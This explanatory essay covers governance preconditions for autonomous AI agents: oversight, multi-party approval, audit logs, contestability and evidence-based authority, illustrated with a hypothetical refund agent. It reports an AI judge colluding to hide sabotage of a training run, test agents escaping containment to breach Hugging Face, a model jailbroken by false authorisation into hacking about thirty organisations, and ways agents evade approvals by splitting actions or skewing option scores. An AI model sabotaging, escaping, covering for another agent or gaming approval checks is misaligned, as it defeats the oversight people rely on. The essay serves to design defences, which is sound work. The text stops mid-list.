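# Governance before autonomy: authorisation, audit logs and the right to challenge as conditions for AI systems that act and learn on their own

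## What does it mean to put governance before autonomy?

Governance before autonomy is the view that an AI system should be allowed to act on its own, or to change its own rules, only once certain controls exist and work. Proposals usually include some mix of human oversight, approval by more than one party, records that nobody can secretly alter, and a way for people to challenge what the system did. This became a practical question in 2025 and 2026, as companies deployed AI systems that send messages, edit databases and move money.

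Engineers call such systems agents, a word so vague for years that the software developer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions of it from people on Twitter. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on the definition that an agent based on a large language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* has nearly the same wording. On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it offers it tools, such as a database search or a payment service, and the model writes a request to use one. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes the next request, until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Because the software runs every request, it can refuse one. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization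 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the moment when the software receives a request as the natural point to check whether the action has permission.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop that gets several hundred refund requests a day builds an agent to handle them. At first the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's refund rules and drafts a reply, and an employee decides whether to send it and pay the refund. Some months later, the shop lets the agent issue refunds itself. Later, it also lets the agent revise the refund rules, because the agent has handled more cases than any employee.

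### Three powers

People often fail to distinguish between three powers when they talk about autonomous AI. The first is the power to select actions. Even the drafting agent has this to a small degree, because it chooses which records to open and what to propose.

Learning from experience means that past cases change how the system behaves later, which can happen without retraining the model. Anthropic describes agents that write notes to a file and read them in later sessions. One that played Pokémon kept notes on which attacks worked against which opponents, and used them to carry on after its working memory was cleared. A refund agent with a notes file could similarly learn that customers who report a crushed box usually have photographs.

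When an agent changes its objectives, it changes what counts as success. Suppose the shop's rules allow returns for 30 days and the agent cuts this to 14 because refunds cost money. Every later decision can be correct under the new rule while customers are worse off. Learning can also change objectives without anyone noticing. If the agent saves a note that long complaints are usually dishonest, the note works as a rule even if it isn't labelled as one. Learning and changing objectives are both forms of self-modification, a lasting change that a system makes to its own memory, instructions, tools, code, weights or objectives.

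The separation matters because a control designed for one power can miss problems with another. For example, checking each payment against the rules will catch a payment that breaks them but let through one that follows a bad rule.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

A system's capability is what it can do, and its authority is what its operator permits it to do. The shop's agent went from drafting refunds to issuing them when the shop connected it to the payment system and gave it permission to pay, though the model may not have changed. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one.

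*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise with capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model with the same tools can operate at any level. The "user" may itself be an AI, which matters for governance because an agent that gets every step approved by the agent that assigned its task scores low on autonomy, even though no person has decided anything. Measurement is also muddled because most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

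In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil rate agents on two scales, one for what an agent could do and one for what it may do. The capability rating sets the most autonomy an agent can have, and a risk assessment determines how much it gets within that limit. One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data and could run the whole job from a single request. A person still approves the consequential repairs, because unsupervised repairs can corrupt other data downstream. A second agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. These cases show that a large firm can deliberately give an agent less autonomy than it is capable of, but Zheng and colleagues give no failure rates for either system,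 so the cases don't show how much harm this prevents.

An agent's authority can also be far narrower than its access. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The user's stored card could pay for many other things, but the agent is authorised to buy only one trip, on one date, for at most $1,500. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no standard way to turn such a request into a limit that machines can check. The parts of the system pass each other a credential without a description of the task.

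The vocabulary is not settled. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats "authority" and "capabilities" as two names for the range of actions an agent can take with its tools and permissions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) uses "capability" to mean any action the system can carry out with the tools it has. In that sense, the shop gave its agent a new capability by connecting the payment service.

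### Before and after

A precondition is a control that must exist and work before an operator grants a given kind of autonomy. The alternative is to respond after a failure, for example by compensating the customer or suing the company. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) separates the question of who pays after a failure from the question of what keeps a doubtful action from going through.

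A control must be in place before an AI system starts to act, even if the control is used only afterwards. People mostly read a log after the event, but it will have no record of the first refund if recording began with the second. An appeals desk also works after the event, but it needs staff and the power to overturn a refusal by the day the first customer writes in. A control that exists only at the start is not enough either. Surapani and colleagues point out that a consent screen shown before a task begins gives nobody the means to step in while the task is running.

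### Four controls

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines oversight as keeping an agent's activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. Oversight is the control that can correct an agent partway through a task. A supervisor who sees an agent refund the same order twice can stop it before it issues more refunds. This works only while the supervisor can keep up, and IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible steps. A checkpoint holds an action until a person or a program allows it.

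Multi-party authorisation is a rule that an action or change goes ahead only if two or more separate parties approve it. It guards against a single approver who is careless, deceived or dishonest. DeBardeleben applies the same idea to machines, arguing that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. The second party does not have to assess the agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) bases approval on attestations, which are signed statements by an identified source that a particular fact is true. The shop's warehouse would sign a statement that the parcel had come back, and the agent's reasoning would play no part in the approval.

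An audit log is a record of what a system did, when, and under whose authority. It can't prevent an action by itself, but it helps people who were not watching at the time find out what happened, including whether the supervisor was watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, aims for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during and after a task. For this, the log should be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected.

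Contestability means that a person affected by a decision or action can challenge it and have it reviewed and put right. That person may know something the company does not, for instance that the courier left the parcel with the wrong neighbour. A supervisor, a second approver and an auditor who work from the same company records can all agree on a mistaken refusal. Challenges still depend on the log, because people need some account of what happened before they can dispute it.

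### What the refund agent would need

While the agent only writes drafts, the employee who decides on each refund provides most of the oversight. Recording the drafts and the employee's changes takes little effort and will help when the shop considers the next step. The risk at this stage is bad advice, which an employee who accepts three hundred drafts a day may miss because they have stopped reading them.

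Once the agent issues refunds, some of its actions are consequential, meaning they change something outside the system and are hard or impossible to undo. The shop can absorb a mistaken $15 refund, but it probably can't recover $4,000 sent to a fraudster. IMDA gives payments above a set amount as an example of a step that needs human approval, and the shop might ask for two approvals on the largest refunds. It would also need a log of every decision and a way to stop the agent immediately.

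Wrongly refused refunds are harder to catch than wrongly paid ones, because no money moves and so a payment limit can't stop them. The shop has little reason to look for these errors, but the customer does, so an appeal route has to be open from the day the agent starts to decide cases alone.

When the agent revises the rules, the shop needs to control the revision itself, because one edit can affect thousands of customers and every later payment that follows the new rule will pass its check. The shop would want approval from at least two people with different interests, perhaps one from finance and one from customer service. It would keep the old rule so that it can restore it, and let customers challenge the rule itself as well as its application to them. Letting an agent revise rules goes beyond the scale that Zheng and colleagues use. At their highest level of permitted autonomy, which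 they nickname "mind off", people still set the policies and the agent works within them.

### A strong and a graduated form

In its strong form, the thesis is that a system should have no autonomy until all the controls work. In its graduated form, the thesis is that each increase in autonomy needs matching controls.

Some researchers go further than either form. Feng and colleagues cite an argument that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, whatever controls are in place. The strong form, by contrast, sets a condition that a developer could meet. Taken literally, though, it forbids the shop's agent to draft a reply until two-party approval and an appeals process are running, even though an employee decides every case. A defender can answer that only consequential actions count as autonomy, but the rule then treats small and large freedoms differently, which brings it close to the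 graduated form.

According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an agent can have more autonomy only if outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker. If oversight means that a person approves each step, an agent under full oversight cannot have much autonomy. Putting governance before autonomy therefore makes sense only if oversight can change form as the agent gains freedom. For example, a person who used to approve each refund could instead set limits, watch the totals and keep the power to stop the system.

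Most recent guidance takes a graduated approach. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) would let operators relax oversight as an agent proves trustworthy, with every increase in autonomy still subject to policy, monitoring and audit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for release criteria that fit an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the range of its capabilities. It cites a scheme from Amazon's cloud business in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy when a security problem appears. For one organisation running one agent with preset tools, Surapani and colleagues would start with identity, enforcement at the moment of action and an audit trail, and add their other requirements as the deployment grows.

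The graduated form requires more judgement, because somebody has to decide which controls match which freedom. A good record at one level is also weaker evidence about the next level than it seems. Ten thousand sound drafts are little evidence of how the agent will cope once fraudsters learn that it can make payments, and almost no evidence of whether it writes fair rules. DeBardeleben also warns that authority can widen in steps that are each reasonable on their own, while the institution's view of the system gets worse. The shop could raise its payment limit by $10 ten times, with a good reason each time, and never have the argument that a single $100 rise would have started.

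## Why build the controls first instead of adding them as problems appear?

Those who want controls in place before an AI agent acts argue that the approach most software companies take, releasing a product and repairing faults as they appear, suits agents badly. Some of an agent's actions are permanent, some of the evidence about them soon disappears, and the agent itself faces no consequences for a mistake. The approach works for a photo app, where a bad release annoys people for a day and the next one fixes it.

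### Actions that nobody can undo

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) describes an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. It can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. Because a control added after a failure affects only later actions, only one already in place could have saved that message. Zeltser would set autonomy separately for each kind of action, so that the agent reads mail on its own while a person approves irreversible steps that could cause serious harm.

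In an article on agents and AI built into physical systems, Kahl argues that existing governance frameworks assume people can reverse what a system did, check on it now and then, and correct its errors later. In Kahl's view, these assumptions fail once a system runs continuously and at speed, and the people who depend on it cannot opt out.

The argument is sound, but it covers only irreversible actions, and engineers can often make an action reversible. The mail agent could move messages to a folder that empties after 30 days. DeBardeleben recommends reversible operations wherever possible, and the Singapore Consensus describes a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. The control still has to come first, because the folder must exist before the first deletion, but it is much less burdensome than requiring a person's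 approval.

### Records that nobody can make later

To correct an agent, people need to know what it did and what information it had at the time. Much of this soon disappears as web pages change, the agent's working memory clears, and administrators edit its permissions. Nobody can recover unrecorded details later, so recording has to begin before the agent starts work. The Singapore Consensus gives a similar reason for requiring audit trails: agents carry out long chains of actions that investigators may struggle to reconstruct afterwards.

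Investigators can sometimes reconstruct much of what an AI system did, but only from traces that some system was already keeping. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions spread over several days.

This argument is the hardest to resist, because logging rarely slows an agent down. But logs can contain customers' messages and other sensitive data, and Google warns in its guidance on agents, which the Singapore Consensus cites, that attackers may target the logs. Logs also omit anything their designers didn't think to record.

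### A system with nothing to lose

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for a difference between delegating to a person and delegating to a machine. The argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions trust people with authority partly because people know that misusing it can cost them their job, their standing or their freedom. That knowledge affects a decision before they make it.
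2. An AI system has no job or standing to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but these are repairs to a product and deter nobody.
3. Legal liability falls on the company, and it reaches the agent only through the controls that the company chooses to build.
4. Something else therefore has to stop a bad action when the agent selects it, and the people who deploy the agent have to build that in beforehand.

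DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent could loosen a numerical tolerance, or drop the diagnostic that reveals the problem. The job would finish, but the evidence that something was wrong would be gone. A scientist who did this knowingly would be taking a personal risk. Better training, which DeBardeleben wants, can make an agent less likely to take the shortcut, but it doesn't give the agent a stake in the outcome.

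One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot or a medical device to account either. Regulators and courts deal with the company, and that seems to work. DeBardeleben partly accepts this, but argues that the company must then meet its responsibility through controls that operate before the system acts. Yet a company that expects to pay for every mistake already has a reason to build those controls early. The asymmetry is more troubling where the company probably won't pay, because each victim loses too little to sue or never learns that a machine made the error. Both may be true of a customer whom the shop's agent wrongly refuses a $15 refund.

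Future systems might also come to value their own continued operation, so that penalties would deter them. DeBardeleben doubts that this would help, since a system with something to protect might resist shutdown or hide its defects. DeBardeleben comes close to accepting the complaint that all this is ordinary operations safety under a new name. Narrow permissions, staged changes and rollback are old ideas, and DeBardeleben thinks much of the useful work lies in applying them.

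The controls required can increase with what a system is allowed to do, and none of these arguments supports withholding all autonomy until every control works. DeBardeleben would require few controls for an assistant that only reads and summarises logs, and far more for one that can change a simulation and submit the job.

### The main statements of the position

The Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents grew out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, developers and officials. It argues that some decisions about an agent's architecture become fixed during design, and that there can be far less opportunity to add meaningful controls after deployment. Its ten principles are grouped by the stage at which each matters most.

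| Stage | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Access only to what the current task needs |
| | Traceable identity | Credentials that show which agent acted, and for whom |
| | Auditability | Records from which authorised people can reconstruct events |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Release criteria that fit the agent's autonomy and setting |
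| | Adversarial resilience | Defences against people or agents who try to manipulate it |
| | Multi-agent stability | Protection against failures that spread between agents |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Checks that the agent still behaves as it did at approval |
| | Interruptibility | A way to pause, stop or reverse it that it can't disable |
| | Legibility | Explanations of its decisions that people can follow |
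| | Human oversight | Human decisions at set points, matched to the risk |

The last four apply while the agent is running, but they also have to be in place before it starts. The companion report calls its findings exploratory and says practice is much less mature for groups of agents than for access control. It also does not cover agents that work exactly as engineered while pursuing the wrong goals.

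Kahl's shorter list of minimal conditions consists of contestability, revisability, halt-capacity and responsibility traceability. People must be able to challenge the system, change it, stop it, and find out who is responsible for it. In a companion article, Kahl ties responsibility to designing and maintaining the arrangements through which people delegate, so it falls on whoever sets them up.

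Kahl treats the four as conditions of legitimate authority, whereas the Singapore Consensus treats its principles mainly as ways to reduce risk. An agent that almost never erred would weaken the risk-based case for controls, but on Kahl's view it would still lack the right to decide people's cases if nobody could challenge it.

Wei, in *AI Autonomous Governance*, also names four conditions: transparency, auditability, the ability to intervene, and traceable responsibility. Wei would widen a system's authority in stages and keep people in charge of the top level of governance. Neither Wei's list nor the Singapore list includes a right to challenge decisions, although the Singapore principle of legibility covers explanations for affected people.

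### Authority that follows the evidence

These principles don't settle how much authority an agent should have on a particular day. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to work this out and keep it up to date. First, the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, sets a ceiling, the most the agent may ever do. For a trading agent, the ceiling might be unsupervised trades of up to $1 million each.

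The software then looks for evidence that justifies some or all of that authority, such as test results. Each piece of evidence must be both valid and applicable. A test that the agent passed in calm markets is still valid during a crash, because the agent did pass it, but it no longer applies, because the test assumed calm conditions. Evidence that meets both conditions can support a claim, for instance that the agent trades safely without supervision. A written policy turns the supported claims into permissions, spending limits and approval requirements. Shajari calls the result effective authority and defines it as a function of five inputs:

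effective authority = F(ceiling, current state, usable evidence, supported claims, policy)

The result can never exceed the ceiling, and the agent may take a consequential action only if the result explicitly permits it.

If the market crashes, the agent has the same model, tools and credentials as the day before, but the evidence from calm markets no longer applies, so it no longer supports the claim. The policy might then cut the agent's trading limit, require a person to approve each trade, or allow it only to make recommendations. When the market calms down, or the agent passes new tests in turbulent conditions, its authority can increase again, though only the principal or another authorised process can raise the ceiling. A change can also expand the agent's authority in one way and reduce it in another, for example if it gains access to a new market but loses the right to trade there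 unsupervised. An agent that has rewritten its own memory or instructions doesn't automatically keep the authority it had before.

An approval can go out of date while an action is waiting. To catch this, the software keeps a counter, called the authority epoch, that goes up by one whenever effective authority changes. In Shajari's example, the software approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. The agent's trading limit then falls, and the counter moves to 42. A checkpoint just before the trade compares the two numbers, rejects the order and requires a new approval. Without this check, the software would carry out the order on the outdated approval.

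Many parts of Shajari's mechanism are older. Shajari credits earlier work on continuous access control, and says that a scheme called Earned Authority already combines a fixed ceiling with a demand for evidence before authority grows. The new part is the explicit chain from evidence through claims to authority. Shajari tested a prototype on scripted scenarios in simulated trading, where it reduced and restored authority, left authority alone when a change was irrelevant, and rejected out-of-date orders. These tests show that the mechanism can work as designed in one setting, but they don't measure how much harm it would prevent.

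The scheme also relies on somebody foreseeing and writing down which conditions each test assumed. If nobody listed market volatility, a crash would not change the agent's authority. But the scheme does make the idea of a precondition more exact, because the conditions that made a test relevant have to keep holding after the agent passes it.

### Counting the errors

Controls added after a problem appears can come too late to undo the harm. Suppose the shop's agent sends 20 refunds a day by a payment method the shop can't reverse. A fault sends 1 refund in 200 to the wrong account, and the shop takes 14 days to notice. By then the agent has sent 280 refunds, of which an average of 280 ÷ 200 = 1.4 went to the wrong account. The chance that at least one did is about 75%. Repairing the agent on day 15 protects later customers but doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong account.

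Closer monitoring has limited benefit because much of the time there is no error to notice. At this error rate, the first wrong refund occurs on the tenth day, on average.

The shop could have an employee check every refund before it goes out. At 3 minutes each, 20 refunds take an hour a day. On average, one refund in 200 is wrong, so if the checks catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, they prevent 1.4 × *c* errors over the 14 days and take 14 hours. Each error prevented therefore takes 10 ÷ *c* hours of checking.

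If *c* is 0.5, that comes to 20 hours, or $600 at a wage of $30 an hour, so checking is worth the cost for $4,000 payments but not for $15 ones. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, the cost rises to $3,000, and checking is barely worthwhile even for the $4,000 payments. The case for this control therefore depends heavily on *c*, which the shop would have to measure. Averages are also a poor guide when one error could ruin the shop, since that error could come on the first day.

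### Can anyone know the right controls in advance?

Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, observes that most governance frameworks assume people can define the rules beforehand and build systems to comply. Rohde thinks this worked when machines replaced physical labour or sped up calculation, but no longer works when people delegate judgement to agents that operate at machine speed. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges the related problem that testing before release is a poor guide to how an agent will behave in use.

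Some controls don't require anyone to predict the fault. A spending limit caps the loss from an error that nobody imagined, and a stop button works whatever the reason for pressing it. For controls that do require prediction, the usual approach is a staged trial, in which the agent moves from drafts to small, reversible actions and gains more authority if the results are good. Zeltser adds that each grant of autonomy should have a named accountable person, an expiry date, and a list of events that would reopen the decision.

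Staged trials can miss rare errors. A 14-day trial of the shop's faulty agent would have about a 25% chance of producing no wrong refunds. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 200, the shop would need about 600 refunds in a row without an error, which takes 30 days. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free refunds, or four years. A trial also detects only the errors that people recognise as errors, so it doesn't answer Rohde's argument where nobody has yet worked out what good judgement would look like.

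### What if waiting does more harm?

Waiting for approval can also hurt people. The trade site People Managing People reports that a coding agent called Kiro dealt with a customer's bug report and released the fix in 25 minutes. An hour's wait for approval would have more than tripled that time, and if the bug was exposing customers' data, the data would have stayed exposed for another hour.

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) proposes minimising the burden of governance subject to a constraint on what the system must deliver. This suits the graduated form, which would have reviewers check only irreversible actions. But how much oversight is enough depends on how "delivery" is defined. If it means refunds paid on time, very little oversight could be enough, and the calculation would leave out customers whom the agent wrongly refused.

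According to Kahl, people now justify fast deployment in defence and industry by treating delay as a risk to the whole system and failures as local and tolerable. The assumption about failures needs checking wherever they are irreversible or harm outsiders. Still, waiting is not always safer. A hospital with an agent that spots sepsis early would have to weigh the harm to patients from the agent's errors against the harm from waiting six months for an appeals process.

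### Rivals that don't wait

A company might accept all of this and still feel unable to act on it, since its caution protects nobody if it loses its customers to a careless competitor. People Managing People quotes Mati Staniszewski, co-founder of the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, as saying that deployment is now the bottleneck and that the companies that ship, learn and scale quickly will win. The site points out that this sequence leaves out governance and that the learning happens on real users.

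Staniszewski's remark is a prediction from someone with a product to sell, and it isn't evidence that careful companies lose. The Singapore Consensus finds that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of agents, which gives sellers a commercial reason to build controls. That reason is strongest for controls that protect the buyer. For example, a shop will more readily pay for a limit on the refunds an agent can issue than for a way for customers to appeal the agent's decisions. Where a control benefits outsiders, a legal duty on every competitor would answer the worry that careful companies lose better than an appeal to self-interest.

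### Controls that exist only on paper

A control can also do harm if it seems more effective than it is. The essay *The Interposition Problem* describes systems that ask the user to confirm every action, however trivial. Users tire of the requests and start approving them unread, so the confirmations provide very little oversight. Automated reviewers can fail as well. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was relying on containment that later failed.

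Defenders can reply that a control meets the precondition only if it works. DeBardeleben would test the whole deployment by giving it a risky change to see whether the monitor catches it, checking that the agent stops when the policy is ambiguous, and trying the rollback under stress. These tests are a good answer to the problem of untried controls, but a weaker one to failures the testers didn't think of. DeBardeleben says that independent review reduces risk but doesn't prove a system is trustworthy.

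A weak control is most dangerous when it is used to justify giving the system more authority. Suppose the shop adds an approval step that catches a tenth of wrong payments, then feels safe enough to let the agent make payments ten times as large. If the agent errs as often as before, the expected loss is nine times what it was without the approval step.

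## Who has to agree before an AI system takes a consequential action?

When one reviewer misses too many bad payments, an obvious remedy is to add another. Accounts departments and armed forces did this long before AI agents existed, and their rules show what a second approver needs to be useful.

### Two clerks and two keys

In accounting, separation of duties means that nobody controls every step of a transaction. A clerk may prepare vouchers and issue cheques, but may not do both for the same payment. A false voucher then leads to a cheque only if a second clerk overlooks it or joins in the fraud. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson formalised the rule for computer systems. They argued that businesses mainly need protection against fraud and error, while military security policies concentrated on keeping secrets.

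The two-person rule requires two people to act together. At a US Minuteman missile base, both officers check the launch order against a sealed code and then turn their keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew at another launch centre must do the same. The officers confirm that the order is genuine, but nobody in the procedure checks whether it is sensible.

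*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes "dual authorization" for computer systems, in which a sensitive command runs only after two authorised people approve it. It suggests rotating the duty so that approvers are less likely to collude. NIST's glossary entry for *two-person control* requires that each person be able to tell when a procedure is incorrect or unauthorised.

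The cockpit rule that many airlines adopted in 2015 only partly met this condition. After a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the plane, airlines began sending a cabin crew member into the cockpit whenever a pilot stepped out. That person could open the door or raise the alarm, but probably couldn't spot a wrong autopilot setting. German airlines had dropped the rule by 2017. Similarly, an employee of the online shop who doesn't know the signs of a fraudulent refund request can approve the refund but can't judge whether the request is genuine.

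### Two out of how many?

If an action always needs approval from the same two people, it can't go ahead while one of them is on holiday. M-of-N approval avoids this by accepting approval from any M members of a team of N. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers it to customers to protect operations such as opening a vault of backups. According to AWS's *Create an approval team*, a team must have at least three approvers and require at least two approvals, and AWS recommends setting M below N.

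Adding a spare approver weakens the check if the number of approvals required stays the same. Suppose each approver misses 30% of bad actions, independently of the others. If there are two approvers and both must agree, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad actions get through. If three people vote and two approvals are enough, the figure rises to 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%, because any of three pairs can now let a bad action through.

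| Rule | Bad actions approved if everyone votes | Chance that enough approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 9% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 22% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 2 of 10 | 85% | Almost 100% |

In a team of ten, three people on average will miss any given bad action, and two are enough to approve it. The shop could let a single refusal block a request, but then one mistaken or obstructive approver could block good requests too. The shop should also keep the agent from choosing whom to ask, since the agent could learn which two approvers are the most lenient.

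### Two people reading the same false record

The 9% figure assumes that the approvers make mistakes independently. But both of the shop's approvers might work from the same order record, and in 20% of bad refunds that record might be false, for example showing that a parcel came back when it didn't. Both approvers would then approve those refunds.

Each approver still misses 30% of bad refunds overall, as before. The false record accounts for 20 percentage points of that, and their own carelessness accounts for the other 10. Those 10 points fall within the 80% of cases where the record is accurate, so each approver misses 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 12.5% of those cases. The chance that both miss a bad refund is therefore:

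0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² = 0.2125, or about 21%

This is more than twice the rate for independent approvers, even though each person is just as careful. Requiring a third approver would cut the rate to 2.7% if all three were independent. With the shared record, it only falls to 20.2%, and adding more people who read that record can't bring it below 20%. The shop would do much better to have the second approver check with the warehouse. If that person still missed 30% of bad refunds, but for unrelated reasons, the rate would return to 9%.

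Approvers can also make the same mistake because they think alike. Two copies of one AI model have the same training, so a request that fools one will often fool the other. Using models from different companies may help, but they can still all be wrong if they read the same false record.

### Asking for evidence

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* starts from the observation that hospitals and courts don't monitor a doctor's or judge's thoughts. For some actions they require evidence from separate sources, and the design does the same for AI agents. One of its examples is a coding agent that has finished a new feature and wants to put it on a live website. The agent can plan and write code as it likes, but it has no credentials for changing the live site. It has to go through four steps:

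1. The agent declares its intent to a central program called the hub. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects attestations from three services: one that runs the software's tests, one that manages code reviews, and one that scans for security flaws. Each service signs its statement with a private key that the agent doesn't have. The signed statement contains the identifier, an expiry time and the facts, for instance that the tests passed and covered 94.2% of the code.
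3. The agent submits the attestations. The hub checks each signature against a list of known keys, confirms that the identifier matches the request, and rejects the request if any statement is out of date or missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the facts. It then either refuses or carries out the deployment, and it logs the decision. It can also issue a narrow permit that lets the agent perform this one action.

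The example policy requires that all tests pass, that they cover at least 80% of the code, and that at least two reviewers approve. It also allows no unresolved review comments and no security flaws rated high or critical. The same facts always produce the same decision, so an auditor can rerun the check later.

The hub can also make one action depend on another. In a medical example, an agent tries to prescribe a controlled drug to a patient transferred from elsewhere. The hub requires attestations about the patient's record, drug interactions and the prescriber's licence, as well as a signed receipt showing that the release of the patient's earlier medical records went through the same process.

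A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* assumes that the attesting services are honest and secure. In its deployment example, both reviewers' approvals reach the hub in a single statement from the code-review service, so anyone who stole that service's key could forge both. An agent may also be able to influence the facts that the services attest to. If it wrote the tests, they might run 94% of the code but check almost nothing, and the testing service would still accurately report 94% coverage.

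Facts can also change after a service has signed them. The expiry time reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a licence that was valid at noon may not be valid at five past. For example, a refund agent could refund the same parcel twice if two requests arrived close together. Each request would have its own identifier and so need its own evidence, but the warehouse would correctly confirm both times that the parcel had come back, and the payment system would correctly confirm both times that nobody had refunded it yet. To prevent this, the payment system would have to reserve the refund for one request while the hub decides.

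The design has a working proof of concept but no measurements of how many bad actions it stops or how long it takes. Because collecting several attestations for each action is slow, *Governing Actions, Not Agents* recommends the method for high-stakes actions and not for high-volume routine work.

### Harm in small steps

A hub that assesses one action at a time can approve every part of a harmful plan. If the shop requires two approvals for refunds above $500, an agent can still send $4,000 to a fraudster as ten refunds of $400, each within the rules.

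In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli describes an attack that an AI company disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group had used the company's model to break into computer systems, targeting roughly thirty organisations. The attackers got the model to comply by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise, and people intervened at only a handful of points. Oktenli concludes that an agent's authority should be checked outside the model, where persuasion can't affect the result, but adds that checking actions in isolation can't show where a sequence of them is leading.

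Oktenli would give an agent less freedom the more critical its target is, so it might gather sensor data on its own but need a person's permission for a strike. This helps when a plan ends in one obviously dangerous act, but not with the ten refunds, where no step is worse than the others. The shop could instead limit the total refunded to any one customer or bank account each month. But a running total works only for harms that somebody has thought to add up, and if an agent spreads its steps across several companies, each company's part looks innocent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* recommends having people review unusual patterns, which again depends on whether those people notice anything.

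### Who writes the list of options?

An approver usually chooses from the options the AI system presents. If an AI agent handling refunds asks a manager to choose between a refusal and a $5 voucher, the manager may pick the voucher without considering a full refund. The agent's decision to leave out the full refund then matters more than the manager's choice of the voucher.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), of the Spanish bank Santander, call influence over the available options "selection power" in *Towards Selection as Power*, and propose taking most of it away from the AI agent. In their design, a fixed program with no goals of its own generates the options and is designed to produce more than necessary. The agent scores each option and gives arguments for and against it, but can't add or remove any.

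A second fixed program then narrows the list. It removes options that break the rules and evens out extreme scores. Next it drops any option that another one beats on every measure, keeps some variety among the rest, and removes those that score below a set minimum. Finally, it draws lots. The system fixes the random numbers for the draw before the agent gives its scores and reveals them only afterwards, so the agent can't tailor its scores to the result. The person sees the surviving options in random order. Taking no action is a valid outcome, so the system doesn't have to present a bad option when it has no good ones.

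De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the system on 15 finance tasks with five kinds of attack. With all the controls on, 45.3% of attacks still succeeded, meaning they biased what the person would see without triggering a block. The most effective attack, exaggerating the scores of a favoured option, worked 83% of the time on average across all the configurations tested, including two so strict that they blocked everything. Attempts to manipulate the order of the options never worked.

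Some controls seemed to matter more than others. Without the rule that preserves variety, the overall success rate rose to 57.3%. Showing the agent the random numbers in advance left it at 45.3%. Each configuration had few runs, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that the agent could still influence outcomes but could no longer dictate them. That is a modest achievement for a system meant for banks, since nearly half of the attacks got through. The tests also used a small, fixed set of options and left out agents that collude with one another. The idea is still valuable because a count of approvals doesn't show who chose the options. If two managers independently choose the voucher, that counts as two approvals, even though both managers chose from the agent's list.

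### Permit, review or deny

Most companies already have software that checks whether a program may use a given system. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) argue in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* that this check doesn't cover whether the program should use the system in the present circumstances. An agent may have permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount, but the access check doesn't determine whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval or falls in a period when the shop has suspended refunds.

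Their design, AgentBound, combines judgements from three sources before an action goes ahead:

- **The delegation** sets out what the agent has permission to do.
- **The owner's rules**, which the owner signs, cover matters such as when the agent must ask a person.
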